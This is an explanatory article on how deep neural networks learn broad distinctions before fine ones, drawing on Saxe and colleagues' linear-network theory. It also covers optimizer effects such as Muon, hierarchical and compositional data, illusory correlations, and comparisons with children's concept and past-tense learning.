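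Additional layers make little difference. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli show in their *Supplementary Information* that deeper linear networks learn somewhat more slowly, but that their modes follow the same kind of S-shaped curve. Every layer contains all the distinctions, both broad and narrow.

These jumps look like Piaget's stages, but no stage prepares the network for the next. The canary–salmon mode grows from the first training step, and its equation does not include the strength of the animal–plant mode. Concepts can therefore appear in a strict order without one being a prerequisite for the next. The parallel improvement that Evanson and colleagues found in GPT-2 may be similar, although GPT-2 is nonlinear and a skill such as forming questions is not a single mode.

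### Why broad distinctions are stronger

The formula shows that the network learns strong modes first. To show that broad distinctions have strong modes, Saxe and colleagues needed a general description of hierarchical data, and they based theirs on evolution. In their description, the items are at the tips of a family tree's branches. Each property starts at the root as present or absent, with equal probability, then passes down the tree with a small chance of switching at every branch. When this is repeated for many properties, items with a recent common ancestor share more properties than distant relatives do.

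For data of this kind, they proved that the modes match the splits in the tree and that broader splits have larger singular values. The squared singular value of a split is an item's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to a neighbouring category. In the four-item example, the canary's total similarity is 3 + 2 = 5 to the animals and 1 + 1 = 2 to the plants, so the squared singular value of the animal–plant split is 5 − 2 = 3. For the split between canary and salmon, it is 3 − 2 = 1. The result is usually larger for a broad category because its total includes more items.

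The delay between levels depends on how much the tree branches. If each level adds the same amount of similarity, the time needed to learn a level is proportional to the square root of the number of categories at that level. So if every category splits into ten smaller ones, each level takes about three times as long to learn as the level above it.

A category's size alone does not give it a strong mode. If the training data omit which items move and which have roots, the remaining five properties no longer distinguish animals from plants as groups. The squared singular values become 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the animal–plant distinction is no stronger than the distinctions within each group. Quinn and Johnson found something similar when they replaced mammals and furniture with arbitrary groups of the same size.

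The theory also covers data without a hierarchy. If the items lie around a ring, as cities might, and nearby items have more in common, the network learns rough location first and finer detail later. Distinctions that cut across the tree of animals, such as male and female, have their own modes. How early the network learns each one depends on how many properties go with it.

Other researchers have since trained a deep linear network on the same kind of hierarchical data, and it again learned the broad distinctions before the finer ones (*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, 2025). As the network learned new distinctions, the effect of each training example on its other predictions also changed.

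### When a category is too weak to learn

Most data are noisier than the four-item table. Suppose a category covers K₁ of N₁ items and K₂ of N₂ properties. Its members have each of the category's properties with probability p, and all other combinations of item and property occur with a lower probability, q. In a deep linear network, a mode contains a pattern over items and a pattern over properties. The two patterns develop together, so the network can find the category's members and the properties that matter at the same time, even though finding either seems to require knowing the other first.

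Whether the network finds the category depends on a single number, which Saxe and colleagues call category coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / q(1 − q)] × K₁K₂ / √(N₁N₂)

The part in square brackets is a signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly the category's properties stand out from the background. The rest of the formula measures the size of the category relative to the data. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. More training on the same data does not help, because random variation hides the category's mode. The threshold is exactly this sharp only for very large tables with at least as many properties as items.

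For example, a dataset might have 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with a category of 40 items and 40 properties. If members have each of the category's properties 60 percent of the time and the background rate is 20 percent, the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 and the coherence C is about 1.26. At the same rates, a category of 30 items and 30 properties would have a coherence of about 0.71, so the network would not detect it.

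Saxe and colleagues say that even a simple network can easily learn the larger category, but by their formula for accuracy, it seems to learn the category only roughly. The overlap between the pattern the network finds and the true list of members is about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tripling the signal-to-noise ratio raises this to about 0.88.

A mode also ranks the members of a category. On the mode that separates birds from fish, a sparrow has a higher value than a penguin because it has more of the properties that distinguish the two. The mode therefore contributes more to the network's predictions about the sparrow. This agrees with experiments in which people are quicker to confirm that typical members belong to a category.

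Coherence depends on the whole dataset, so a change to some items can alter the categories of others. Suppose the network also learns that canaries and roses are brightly colored. The shared mode and the animal–plant mode change little, but two new modes replace the ones that separated the items within each pair. One separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak. The other separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose. The salmon is now grouped with different items, although its own properties haven't changed.

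### When the basic level comes first

Deep networks trained on data from the branching process always learn the broadest distinction first, though children who sort and name pictures usually master "dog" before "animal". The children's greater age and the frequency of basic-level names such as "dog" may explain part of this difference. But in experiments with invented categories that appear with equal frequency, people still often learn the basic level first.

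Saxe and colleagues therefore looked for data that would produce a basic-level advantage in the network too. They proposed data with negative similarity between basic categories, meaning that properties common in one tend to be missing in the other. This lowers the singular value of the superordinate distinction and raises that of the basic one.

A simple example has eight items in two superordinate categories, each made up of two basic categories with two items. An item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.6 to its partner, 0.2 to each item in the neighbouring basic category, and 0 to everything in the other superordinate category. The squared singular values are 2.0 for the superordinate split, 1.2 for the basic split and 0.4 for the subordinate split, so the network learns the superordinate level first. If the similarity of 0.2 changes to −0.2, the value for the superordinate split drops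 to 1.2 and the value for the basic split rises to 2.0. The network then learns the basic level first, the superordinate level second and the subordinate level last, which is the order Mervis and Crisafi found in children.

But the same equations imply that, in an evenly branching tree, a network learns the basic level before the superordinate level only if neighbouring basic categories are less alike than items from different superordinate categories. For example, a bird would have to resemble a fish less than it resembles an oak. That could be true of the few properties that matter in a particular task, but it is hard to believe of everything a child learns about birds, fish and trees. The theory therefore shows that a network can learn the basic level first, but not that children do so for this reason.

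### Extending a new fact to other items

The theory also predicts how a network will generalise a new fact. Suppose that the network has partly learned the four items, and then learns that the canary has an unfamiliar property, x. Saxe and colleagues add an output unit for x and train only the weights that lead to it from the hidden layer, so the new fact cannot disturb older knowledge. The network's prediction that another item j has the property, when it learned the fact about item i, is

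ŷ = (hⱼ · hᵢ) / ‖hᵢ‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden activities for the two items. The dot means multiplying them unit by unit and adding the results, and ‖hᵢ‖² is the dot product of hᵢ with itself. The network extends the fact from one item to the other more readily when their hidden activities are more similar.

Each mode adds √a(t) times the item's value in the pattern v to the hidden activity, so the prediction changes as the modes grow. Early on, the shared mode dominates and all four items produce similar hidden activity. At 1.5τ in the example, a fact about the canary extends to the salmon with strength 0.95 and to the oak with strength 0.77. These values fall to 0.76 and 0.21 at 3τ, and to 0.37 and 0.14 by the end of training. The network does not generalise before any mode has grown, so generalisation narrows only after the network has learned what the items share.

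A similar formula describes what the network infers about a new item from a familiar property. If the network learns at 1.5τ that a "blick" can move, it also predicts, with a strength of 0.56, that the blick has roots. By the end of training, the strength of this prediction has fallen to −0.21.

Mandler and McDonough saw a similar narrowing in toddlers. After being shown how to wash toy dishes, the youngest children used a sink and a bathtub interchangeably. Carey's results fit less well. Four-year-olds extended facts from people to dogs more readily than from dogs to people. In the formula, the two directions can differ only because of ‖hᵢ‖², which divides the prediction. This term tends to be larger for an item with many known properties, which weakens generalisation from that item. Young children presumably know more about people than about dogs, so the formula would predict the opposite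 of what Carey found.

The hidden activity also helps explain how different learners can form similar concepts. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random weights. When the starting weights were small, individual units behaved differently in the two networks, but the similarities between items were almost identical. These similarities also differed between networks when the starting weights were large. Humans and monkeys show similar similarity patterns in the visual cortex. Saxe and colleagues suggest that both brains may have found nearly optimal solutions to the same environment, though they call this speculative.

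### A test with adults

In *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*, Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) tested the predicted order by teaching 49 adults the properties of unfamiliar planets. The planets were arranged in the same hierarchy as the canary, salmon, oak and rose. On each trial, a participant saw a planet, chose three properties and then learned the right answer.

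The participants learned the properties at the top of the hierarchy fastest and were nearly perfect on them in the later blocks. They did better on the middle level than on the properties unique to one kind of planet. The researchers also trained networks on the same task, varying the size of the starting weights. The networks that started with small weights matched the participants' answers most closely, both with and without nonlinear units.

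These results support the order more than the predicted jumps. Accuracy differed clearly between levels, but the difference in how quickly the levels improved over the eight blocks was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). Participants could also learn the property common to all the planets without looking at them, so high accuracy on that property is weak evidence about categories. Adults who learn about planets in one session already know how hierarchies work, whereas infants may not.

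### What the theory assumes

The formula is accurate only if learning is slow, the starting weights are small and roughly balanced between the layers, and the data stay the same throughout training. It does not apply to a network that has already learned a good deal when training begins. If any of these conditions fails, the order in which the network learns categories can change.

The theory also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, so no two items look more alike than any others. Saxe and colleagues suggest that the inputs could represent the output of an image-recognition network or activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Part of the hippocampus seems to make similar patterns more distinct. In either case, the learner can already tell the items apart and only needs to learn facts about them. The theory therefore describes something closer to what Mandler calls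 conceptual categories than to the perceptual categories infants form while looking at pictures of cats.

Linearity limits a network's ability to generalise facts more than its ability to memorise them. Because every item in the example has its own input unit, a linear network can learn any table of properties without error. But it can fail on new inputs when a property depends on a combination of features, such as being large or striped but not both. Saxe and colleagues proved that hierarchical data produce a broad-to-narrow order in deep linear networks. For nonlinear networks, their evidence is the close resemblance between their solution and Rogers and McClelland's simulation, which does not prove that the result holds there.

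They also say that the theory covers only a very small part of how people understand meaning. It does not cover how context changes meaning, how people work out causes, or how they keep track of who did what to whom in an event. It also leaves out theory of mind (the ability to understand what others believe and want) and the loss of knowledge in dementia. They think all of these require nonlinear processing.

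## What can change the order

The formula that Saxe and colleagues derived also assumes plain gradient descent and equally frequent items, and few practical networks meet all of its conditions. Dropping some of these conditions only makes the order in which a network learns distinctions less clear-cut, but dropping others can reverse it.

### Nonlinear networks

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported that image classifiers at first behave much like linear classifiers and learn more complicated patterns later. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme form of it in networks trained on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the answer perfectly. Scrambling the complex features didn't change the networks' accuracy, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance.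 So a network may never learn a complex feature if a simple one is enough to predict the answer.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers an explanation that covers many kinds of network. It relies on saddles, which are settings of the weights where the loss is level but moving in some directions would still lower it, as at the top of a mountain pass. Near a saddle, the corrections to the weights are tiny, so training almost stops.

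These saddles correspond to the solutions of smaller networks. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has learned as much as it can. Its answers are still poor, but its corrections have shrunk to zero. A network with 100 hidden units can compute the same answers with 99 of them switched off, and Zhang and colleagues proved that its corrections are then zero too. This point is usually a saddle in the larger network, because the idle units could reduce the loss if their connections started with a little strength.

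A large network can also go on behaving like a small one while it learns. If two units have identical weights, for example, they receive identical corrections and stay identical. Starting from small weights, many networks therefore learn in a cycle. They improve while using effectively one unit, slow down near the best solution that one unit allows, and then bring another into use. What counts as a simple solution depends on the kind of network:

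| Network | A simple solution has |
|---|---|
| Linear | few modes |
| ReLU (units that output zero for negative inputs) | few kinks, where the slope of the output changes |
| Convolutional (common for images) | few kernels, the small filters that the network applies across an image |
| Self-attention (used in language models) | few attention heads, which select the words to draw information from |

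In a linear network trained on hierarchical data, distinctions that are "simple" in this sense are also broad, because the strongest modes are the broadest distinctions. This does not always hold in a ReLU network, where the first kink the network learns might not separate broad categories such as animals and plants.

The pauses can also have different causes. In linear networks they come from the data, because modes with larger singular values grow faster. In a simplified form of self-attention, they come from chance differences between the heads' starting weights. Stronger heads grow faster, and their growth is faster than exponential. Suppose two heads start with strengths of 0.010 and 0.009, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its strength. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.08, whereas with exponential growth it would have reached 0.9.

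In one test, Zhang and colleagues gave all the modes in the data the same singular value. The linear networks then learned everything in one jump after an initial pause, but the self-attention networks still learned in stages. Adding heads shortened the pauses in the self-attention networks, whereas adding units to the linear networks made little difference. So a sudden improvement in a language model does not show that the data contain one strong distinction and one weak one, because the model's random starting weights might produce the same learning curve.

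The explanation does not cover every network. Networks with tanh units, which respond along an S-shaped curve, probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. The analysis of training applies only to two-layer networks, although simulations of many deeper ones showed similar stages. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proved a related result for the first step in deep ReLU networks. On the best route away from the initial saddle, one pattern dominates the weights of the deeper layers.

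### Large starting weights

The equations for the two layers of a linear network show why the size of the starting weights matters. Here c and d are again the strengths with which the two layers carry a mode, a = cd is the mode's strength in the whole network, and s is its singular value. Without assuming that c and d are equal, the equations combine into

τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a)

If both layers start with small, equal strengths, c² + d² is 2a, which gives the S-shaped curves. If c instead starts at 3 and d at 0 for every mode, the network's output is still zero at first, but c² + d² is already 9 and changes little afterwards. In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, every mode then reaches half its final strength at about 0.08τ. As in a shallow network, the broad distinction does not come first.

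In what researchers call the lazy regime, a network's weights change little relative to their size during training. In the rich regime, which produces the stages, its internal representations change substantially. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, found exact solutions for linear networks across the range between the two. They emphasise that a network with small weights can still be lazy if its layers differ greatly in scale.

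Large starting weights do not always remove the stages. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights that contained only a few patterns, and these networks still paused and jumped. With random weights of intermediate size, the pauses became less distinct, but the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. The stages seem to depend on how close the starting weights are to those of a simpler network.

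Lazy networks can also learn in a particular order. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), extremely wide networks in this regime compare inputs using a similarity measure that is fixed at the start and, in common architectures, strongly favours simple functions. Because the network does not form new categories as it learns, the order depends on the architecture and on how the inputs are presented. In the four-item example, the inputs have no similarities the network can use, so it learns them in no particular order.

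People may be closer to the rich regime, since the adults in the planet experiment answered most like networks with small starting weights.

### Muon and the size of each step

An optimizer is the rule that turns the slopes of the loss into changes in the weights. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps in directions where the slope is steeper. Muon, introduced in 2024, splits the slopes for each weight matrix into modes and gives every mode the same step size. It often trains networks faster, and developers have used it for large language models such as DeepSeek-V4.

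Strong modes lose their advantage when the optimizer takes equal steps along every mode. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies a simplified version of Muon on a problem equivalent to the two-layer linear network. Once the weights have lined up with the modes in the data, all the modes grow at the same rate. Weak modes finish first because they have less growing to do.

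Muon reverses the order in the four-item example. If the mode that all four items share reaches half its final strength at step 100, the animal–plant mode reaches half strength at about step 80, and the modes within each pair do so at about step 60. With gradient descent, the corresponding steps would be 100, 145 and 232. When a network trained with Muon has fully learned the difference between the canary and the salmon, it predicts "flies" for the canary with a strength of 0.74, but "moves" with a strength of only 0.48.

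The same effect helps networks learn rare classes. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) showed that when some classes are more common than others, the singular value of each class's mode is proportional to the class's frequency, so gradient descent learns common classes first. They also trained image classifiers on photographs in which the common classes had 20 times as many examples as the rare ones. Those trained with Muon did better on the rare classes than those trained with two other optimizers, especially early in training.

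In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) looked for drawbacks of the training method. They trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and added a bright pixel to each image, in a position that depended on the digit, so a network could identify a digit by its shape or by the pixel. The network trained with gradient descent relied on shape alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. On test images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit, the gradient descent network more often followed the shape, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, the Muon network was better at recognising digits by shape, because the gradient descent network now relied more on the pixel.

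Random variation between training examples can restore the usual order. Networks normally learn from small batches of examples, and the slopes differ from batch to batch. Muon ignores how steep a slope is but still depends on its direction. When a slope is shallow, the variation often flips its direction, so many of the steps cancel out. Strong modes have steeper slopes, which keep their direction more reliably, so over many batches these modes grow faster again. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, derived this effect for linear networks and confirmed it in simulations. In their equations, the modes are less separated than under gradient descent, but the separation increases with the number of layers.

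It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a language model with 162 million weights and measured its effective rank, which is roughly the number of patterns its weights use. Quadrupling the batch size without changing the learning rate raised the effective rank by only 0.6 percent. Effective rank also describes the finished model, not the order in which it learned. Batches do not always restore the order that gradient descent would produce, since Dragutinović and colleagues trained on batches in the digit experiment and Muon still picked up the pixel earlier.

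### Frequency and shared properties

Even with gradient descent, the order depends on the data. Suppose the canary and the salmon appear three times as often as the oak and the rose. The correlations that drive learning then have singular values of about 6.8 for what the animals share, 3.0 for canary versus salmon, 2.0 for what the plants share, and 1.0 for oak versus rose. With unequal frequencies, these values describe only how fast the modes grow at first, but the order still changes. The network learns to tell the canary from the salmon before it learns that plants have roots. This happens once the animals appear more than about twice as often as the plants. In a crude sense, the network still separates animals from plants first, because it has learned some properties of animals and almost none of plants.

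A change in the properties can reverse the order more completely. Suppose all four items appear equally often again, but the canary and the rose are also bright and live in homes, while the salmon and the oak are dull and live in the wild. The canary now has five properties. It shares three of them with the rose, two with the salmon and one with the oak. The squared singular values of the two main splits are:

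- animals versus plants: 5 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 3
- household versus wild: 5 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 5

The network now separates household things from wild things first. With the same starting weights as before, that split reaches half its final strength at 1.72τ, and the animal–plant split does so at 2.15τ. If the items differed in brightness but not in where they lived, the two splits would reach that point at the same time. Predicting the order therefore requires knowing both the living things and which of their properties the learner encounters.

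Differences that are easier to see have a similar advantage. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), researchers trained image generators on objects that varied in colour and size. The generators learned to control colour in fewer steps when the two colours were further apart, and the same was true of size. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) used a simpler task and found that networks tended to learn a concept earlier when its signal was stronger and its examples were more diverse.

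### Kinds and parts

Networks often learn the most general category in a taxonomy first, such as animal before bird or robin. In a hierarchy of parts, such as letters, words and sentences, they usually start with the smallest parts, which looks like the opposite direction.

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) created an artificial hierarchy of parts called the random hierarchy model. Each class, such as a type of picture, can be made from any of m combinations of high-level features, such as a face and a body. Each of these features can in turn be made from any of m combinations of smaller features, and so on down to visible details such as edges. The combinations are chosen at random, but each belongs to only one higher-level feature. The network receives the visible details and has to identify the class.

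To do this efficiently, the network has to learn which combinations of details mean the same thing. It can learn this from correlations, because interchangeable combinations occur equally often with each class. Once it represents them as the same feature, it can learn patterns among those features. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) reports that the number of training examples a deep network needs is proportional to the number of classes multiplied by mᴸ, where m is the number of interchangeable combinations for each feature and L is the number of levels. With 8 classes, 4 combinations per feature and 3 levels, this product is 8 × 4³ = 512. For a shallow network, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the input.

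In language, distance adds to this effect. Neighbouring letters may belong to the same syllable, but distant letters are usually connected only through the structure of the whole sentence, so the correlation between them is weaker and a network needs more text to distinguish it from chance. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) also cites experiments in which an older kind of language model learned short-range dependencies first and then built longer ones on them.

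But networks do not always learn the parts first. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sentences of four symbols. Each sentence came from a two-level tree. A root symbol produced two hidden symbols, the first of which produced the first two visible symbols and the second the last two. The network had to predict the fourth visible symbol. The third was a direct clue, while the first two helped only through the root.

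In some of the grammars, each symbol could expand in many ways. The networks first learned to use the third symbol, then stopped improving for a long time before learning to use the first two. With a vocabulary of 48 symbols, the second improvement took roughly a thousand times as much training as the first. Doubling the vocabulary doubled the time to the first improvement and multiplied the time to the second by about eight. In other grammars, each symbol had only a few likely expansions, and the networks learned both levels in a single step. The first two symbols were even more informative relative to the third in these grammars, so the researchers ruled out a lack of useful information as the reason for the long wait in the first group.

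Models trained on ordinary text show some signs of the same progression. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a language model with about 165 million weights whose text stayed coherent over longer stretches as training continued. It compares this with how children first group sounds into syllables, then form words and combine them into phrases. The comparison is only qualitative, and longer coherence does not show that the model learned syllables or phrases as units. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an artificial grammar. Its model learned which symbols could come next by about 4,000 training steps, but probes for the deeper structure of the sentences improved only after substantial training.

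Neural networks' tendency to learn strong correlations first can lead them from broad categories to narrow ones, or from small patterns to larger ones. In a taxonomy of living things, the strongest correlations usually separate broad groups that differ in many properties, while in text they usually connect neighbouring symbols. A language model can therefore learn spelling before sentence structure, and learn that a canary is an animal before it learns what distinguishes canaries from other birds.

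### What comes from the learner and what from the data

The order in which a network learns distinctions depends on how strong each one is in the data, on the network, and on how it is trained. Networks trained by gradient descent from small starting weights usually learn stronger distinctions first. In lazy networks this advantage can disappear, and training with Muon without noise can reverse it. Random starting weights can also affect when a self-attention network makes its next jump.

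Even if children and networks both separate animals from plants before canaries from salmon, they may have little in common beyond similar data and some way of favouring strong patterns, and gradient descent is only one such way. A stricter test would change the data for both. Researchers could teach children and networks about invented creatures with properties that make one split stronger, then teach new groups of learners about creatures with properties that favour another. If the order switched in the networks but not in the children, the original agreement would be weak evidence about how children learn.

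## Temporary errors on the way to correct knowledge

*Conceptual Change in Childhood* reports that some young children say worms have bones. Presumably nobody told them this, and they can't have seen it. But a child who learns broad distinctions first may know that worms are animals and that animals have bones before learning which animals have none. If networks make the same mistakes at the same stage, that would be stronger evidence that they learn the way children do than acquiring concepts in the same order would be, because fewer kinds of learner would make those mistakes.

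Researchers who study concepts call a temporary false belief of this kind an illusory correlation. Social psychologists use the term differently, for a link that people wrongly perceive between a group and a behaviour.

### Beliefs that nobody taught

Illusory correlations are hard to explain on the simplest account of learning, in which a child stores one association after another. If that account were right, knowledge of worms should grow steadily, and a link between worms and bones should never form. Rogers and McClelland (2007), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, list beliefs that seem to contradict experience among six findings that led psychologists towards the idea that children hold theories. On this view, the child applies a rough theory of what is inside animals to worms. The theory may come from what the child knows about people. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between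 Children and Adults*, interprets one boy's reasoning about worms in terms of what babies cannot do, such as talk, walk or eat by themselves.

The belief could also be a sensible guess. An adult who has never heard of lampreys would probably guess that these eel-like fish have bones, but their skeletons are made of cartilage. Such a guess requires no theory or special way of learning. The network's error is more surprising because it appears even when the training data contradict it every time.

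### How a network comes to predict that salmon fly

In the example with the canary, salmon, oak and rose, only the canary flies, so the right answer for "flies" is 0 every time the salmon comes up in training. A deep linear network's prediction that the salmon flies nevertheless rises at first, then falls back to zero.

Saxe and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into the contributions of the modes. A mode contributes a(t) × u × v, where a(t) is its current strength, u is the property's value in the mode and v is the item's value. Once the network has fully learned the modes, they contribute the following amounts to "salmon flies":

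- what all four items share: +0.25, because one item in four flies
- animal versus plant: +0.25, because one animal in two flies, which raises the average for animals to 0.5
- canary versus salmon: −0.5, because the animal that flies is the canary

The fourth mode, oak versus rose, contributes nothing. The contributions sum to the correct value, zero, but the network learns the two positive ones first. If each mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the prediction peaks at about 0.38 near 2.6τ. The table gives the network's predictions for this and three other combinations.

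| Time | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies | Salmon has roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2τ | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 3τ | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4τ | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5τ | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 2τ the network hardly distinguishes the two animals, so what it learns about the canary's flying also affects the salmon.

Training can make one error worse because its corrections reduce the total error over all items and properties. When the network has learned only the shared mode, its squared errors add up to 5. Learning the animal–plant mode reduces the total to 2, mainly because the predictions for "moves" and "has roots" are now right. The squared error on "salmon flies" rises from 0.06 to 0.25, but this increase is small compared with the improvement elsewhere.

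Smaller starting weights make the illusion stronger. If the modes start at a millionth instead of a thousandth, the animal–plant mode is almost complete before the canary–salmon mode has a noticeable effect, and the prediction reaches 0.48. The prediction cannot exceed 0.5, the proportion of animals in the example that fly.

A shallow network that starts from zero never makes the error, because all its modes reach the same fraction of their final strength at the same time, so their contributions always cancel. At the halfway point, they are 0.125, 0.125 and −0.25. Saxe and colleagues proved that every prediction in such a network moves steadily towards its correct value. In a deep network trained with the simplified version of Muon, the error has the opposite sign, because the canary–salmon mode finishes first. At that point the prediction for "salmon flies" is about −0.26.

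The effect also occurs in nonlinear networks. Rogers and McClelland (2003), in a draft of *Semantic Cognition*, simulated illusory correlations in a nonlinear network that receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and has to activate the right completions. The linear theory later showed when such errors must occur. A prediction is likely to rise and then fall whenever a strong mode and a weaker one push it in opposite directions.

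### Do children's false beliefs follow the same curve?

Carey's report shows that some children hold the belief about worms. If children learn as the network does, this belief should be weak at first, grow as they learn what animals have in common, and fade as they learn how animals differ. Asking children of only one age cannot show whether it does.

The theory also predicts an order among the errors. In the table, "salmon has roots" fades well before "salmon flies", because the animal–plant mode corrects the first and the weaker canary–salmon mode corrects the second. If children learn this way, they should stop attributing animal properties to plants before they stop attributing dog properties to worms. A study that followed the same children for years, like the one needed to test Carey's theory, could test this prediction.

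The network would still differ from a child in that its training data include a 0 for every property an item lacks, while few people tell a child what worms don't have. A child could give up the belief simply because someone corrected it. The network's explanation would gain support if children gave up the belief without being corrected, after learning other facts that set worms apart, such as that they are soft all the way through and have no legs.

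### How often children say "goed"

Children's verbs provide far more data. Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 are irregular (Marcus, 1996, *Why do children say "breaked"?*). Children apply the regular ending to some of these verbs and say "goed" or "breaked". Parents almost never make these errors, so simple imitation can't explain them.

Psychologists have long described overregularization errors, such as "goed", as part of a U-shaped curve. The child first says "went", then "goed", and finally "went" again. Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) tested this description in *Overregularization in language acquisition* by analysing 11,521 irregular past tense forms in the everyday speech of 83 children.

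They found that the errors were rare. The median child overregularized 2.5 percent of irregular past tense forms, and the rate stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years. But consistent with one part of the U-shape, children used irregular forms correctly for an extended period before their first error. The errors began when children started to mark the past tense of regular verbs reliably and stopped saying things like "yesterday I walk".

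Marcus and colleagues explain the errors with two systems, a memory for irregular forms and a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb. When the child remembers "went", the memory blocks the rule. When memory fails, the child uses the rule and says "goed". A child who has not yet learned the rule says "go" instead, which does not count as an overregularization. The first overregularizations would therefore appear after the child learns the rule, even if the child remembers "went" as well as before.

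However, the low average may hide longer periods of overregularization. Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, argued that the overall rate would be low for most children even if forms like "goed" were a real alternative in their grammar. If a child produces 950 past tense forms of very common verbs correctly and gets half of 50 forms of rarer verbs wrong, the overall error rate is only 2.5 percent. Maratsos found substantial periods of overregularization in three children, Abe, Adam and Sarah, who were recorded from age two to about five. Abe's rate was much higher than the others'.

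*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023), a later review, reports that overregularization makes up 5 to 10 percent of what children produce in English, German and Spanish. The opposite error, such as "wang" for "winged" by analogy with "sang", is far rarer, at under 1 percent for German participles, 0.2 percent in English and 0.01 percent in Spanish. A model of how children learn verbs should therefore reproduce a dip in accuracy after a period of correct use, errors mostly confined to some verbs, and a strong preference for the regular ending.

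### The past-tense debate

Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network seemed to produce the U-shaped curve without a rule. It represented each verb as groups of three neighbouring sounds, and a single layer of adjustable weights converted the stems of both regular and irregular verbs into the past tense. The network first got the irregular verbs right, then overregularized them, and later recovered.

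Steven Pinker and Alan Prince (1988) objected that Rumelhart and McClelland had produced the curve by changing the training words. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) recounts that the network started on irregular verbs and then received many regular ones. Rumelhart and McClelland thought that children's early vocabulary was similarly full of irregular verbs. But a survey of speech to children found that the ratio of regular to irregular verbs stays constant while they learn, and other studies found no early surplus of irregular verbs among those that children understand or use. Marcus and colleagues later added that overregularization did not increase with the number or proportion of regular verbs in the parents' speech, the children's speech or the children's vocabulary.

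Pinker and Prince also estimated that the network ranked the right past tense first for only about 67 percent of verbs. It produced blends such as "ated", which children hardly ever say, and often gave regular verbs irregular forms, such as "pang" for "pinged". Pinker and Prince thought that some of these problems would affect any network.

Later models addressed part of this criticism. Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained networks on invented verbs in the early 1990s and argued that children switch between right and wrong forms of individual verbs at different times, rather than going through one long dip that affects all irregular verbs. They called this pattern a micro U-shape. In another series of simulations, described in *Connectionists Approaches to Language Processing and Acquisition*, Plunkett trained a three-layer network while varying how many verbs belonged to each class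 and how often they occurred.

Kirov and Cotterell revisited the problem with a more modern network that reads a verb one sound at a time and writes its past tense the same way. They used 4,039 English verbs, 168 of them irregular, and kept the training verbs the same throughout. After 100 passes through the training verbs, the network was right on 99.8 percent of them, and on 98.9 percent of new regular verbs but only 28.6 percent of new irregular ones. Its mistakes on the new irregular verbs were ones a child might make, such as "throwed", and it produced no blends like "ated".

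Kirov and Cotterell found that during training the network alternated between wrong and right past-tense forms of some verbs, but they found no general dip in accuracy. For "cling", the network produced "clinged" after 5 passes, "clung" after 11, "clinged" again after 14 and "clung" after 18, and it switched once more before settling on the right form. For many of the verbs they show, the network also started with an error, whereas children usually start with the right form.

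The network may have lacked early success with irregular verbs because Kirov and Cotterell presented every verb equally often. Only about 4 percent of the examples were therefore irregular, and "went" was no more common than "clung". In real speech the most common verbs are mostly irregular, so children get many chances to learn "went" before they notice the regular pattern. Kirov and Cotterell chose equal frequencies because people seem to generalise from how many different verbs follow a pattern, rather than from how often they hear them. This choice may be right for learning the rule, but it removes the most likely reason for learning the exceptions early.

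Small language models learn verbs more as children do, from sentences instead of from a list of stems and past tenses. *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models* (Haga et al., 2024) found clear U-shaped curves for certain verbs in such models, but the kinds of error the models tended to make did not fully match those of children.

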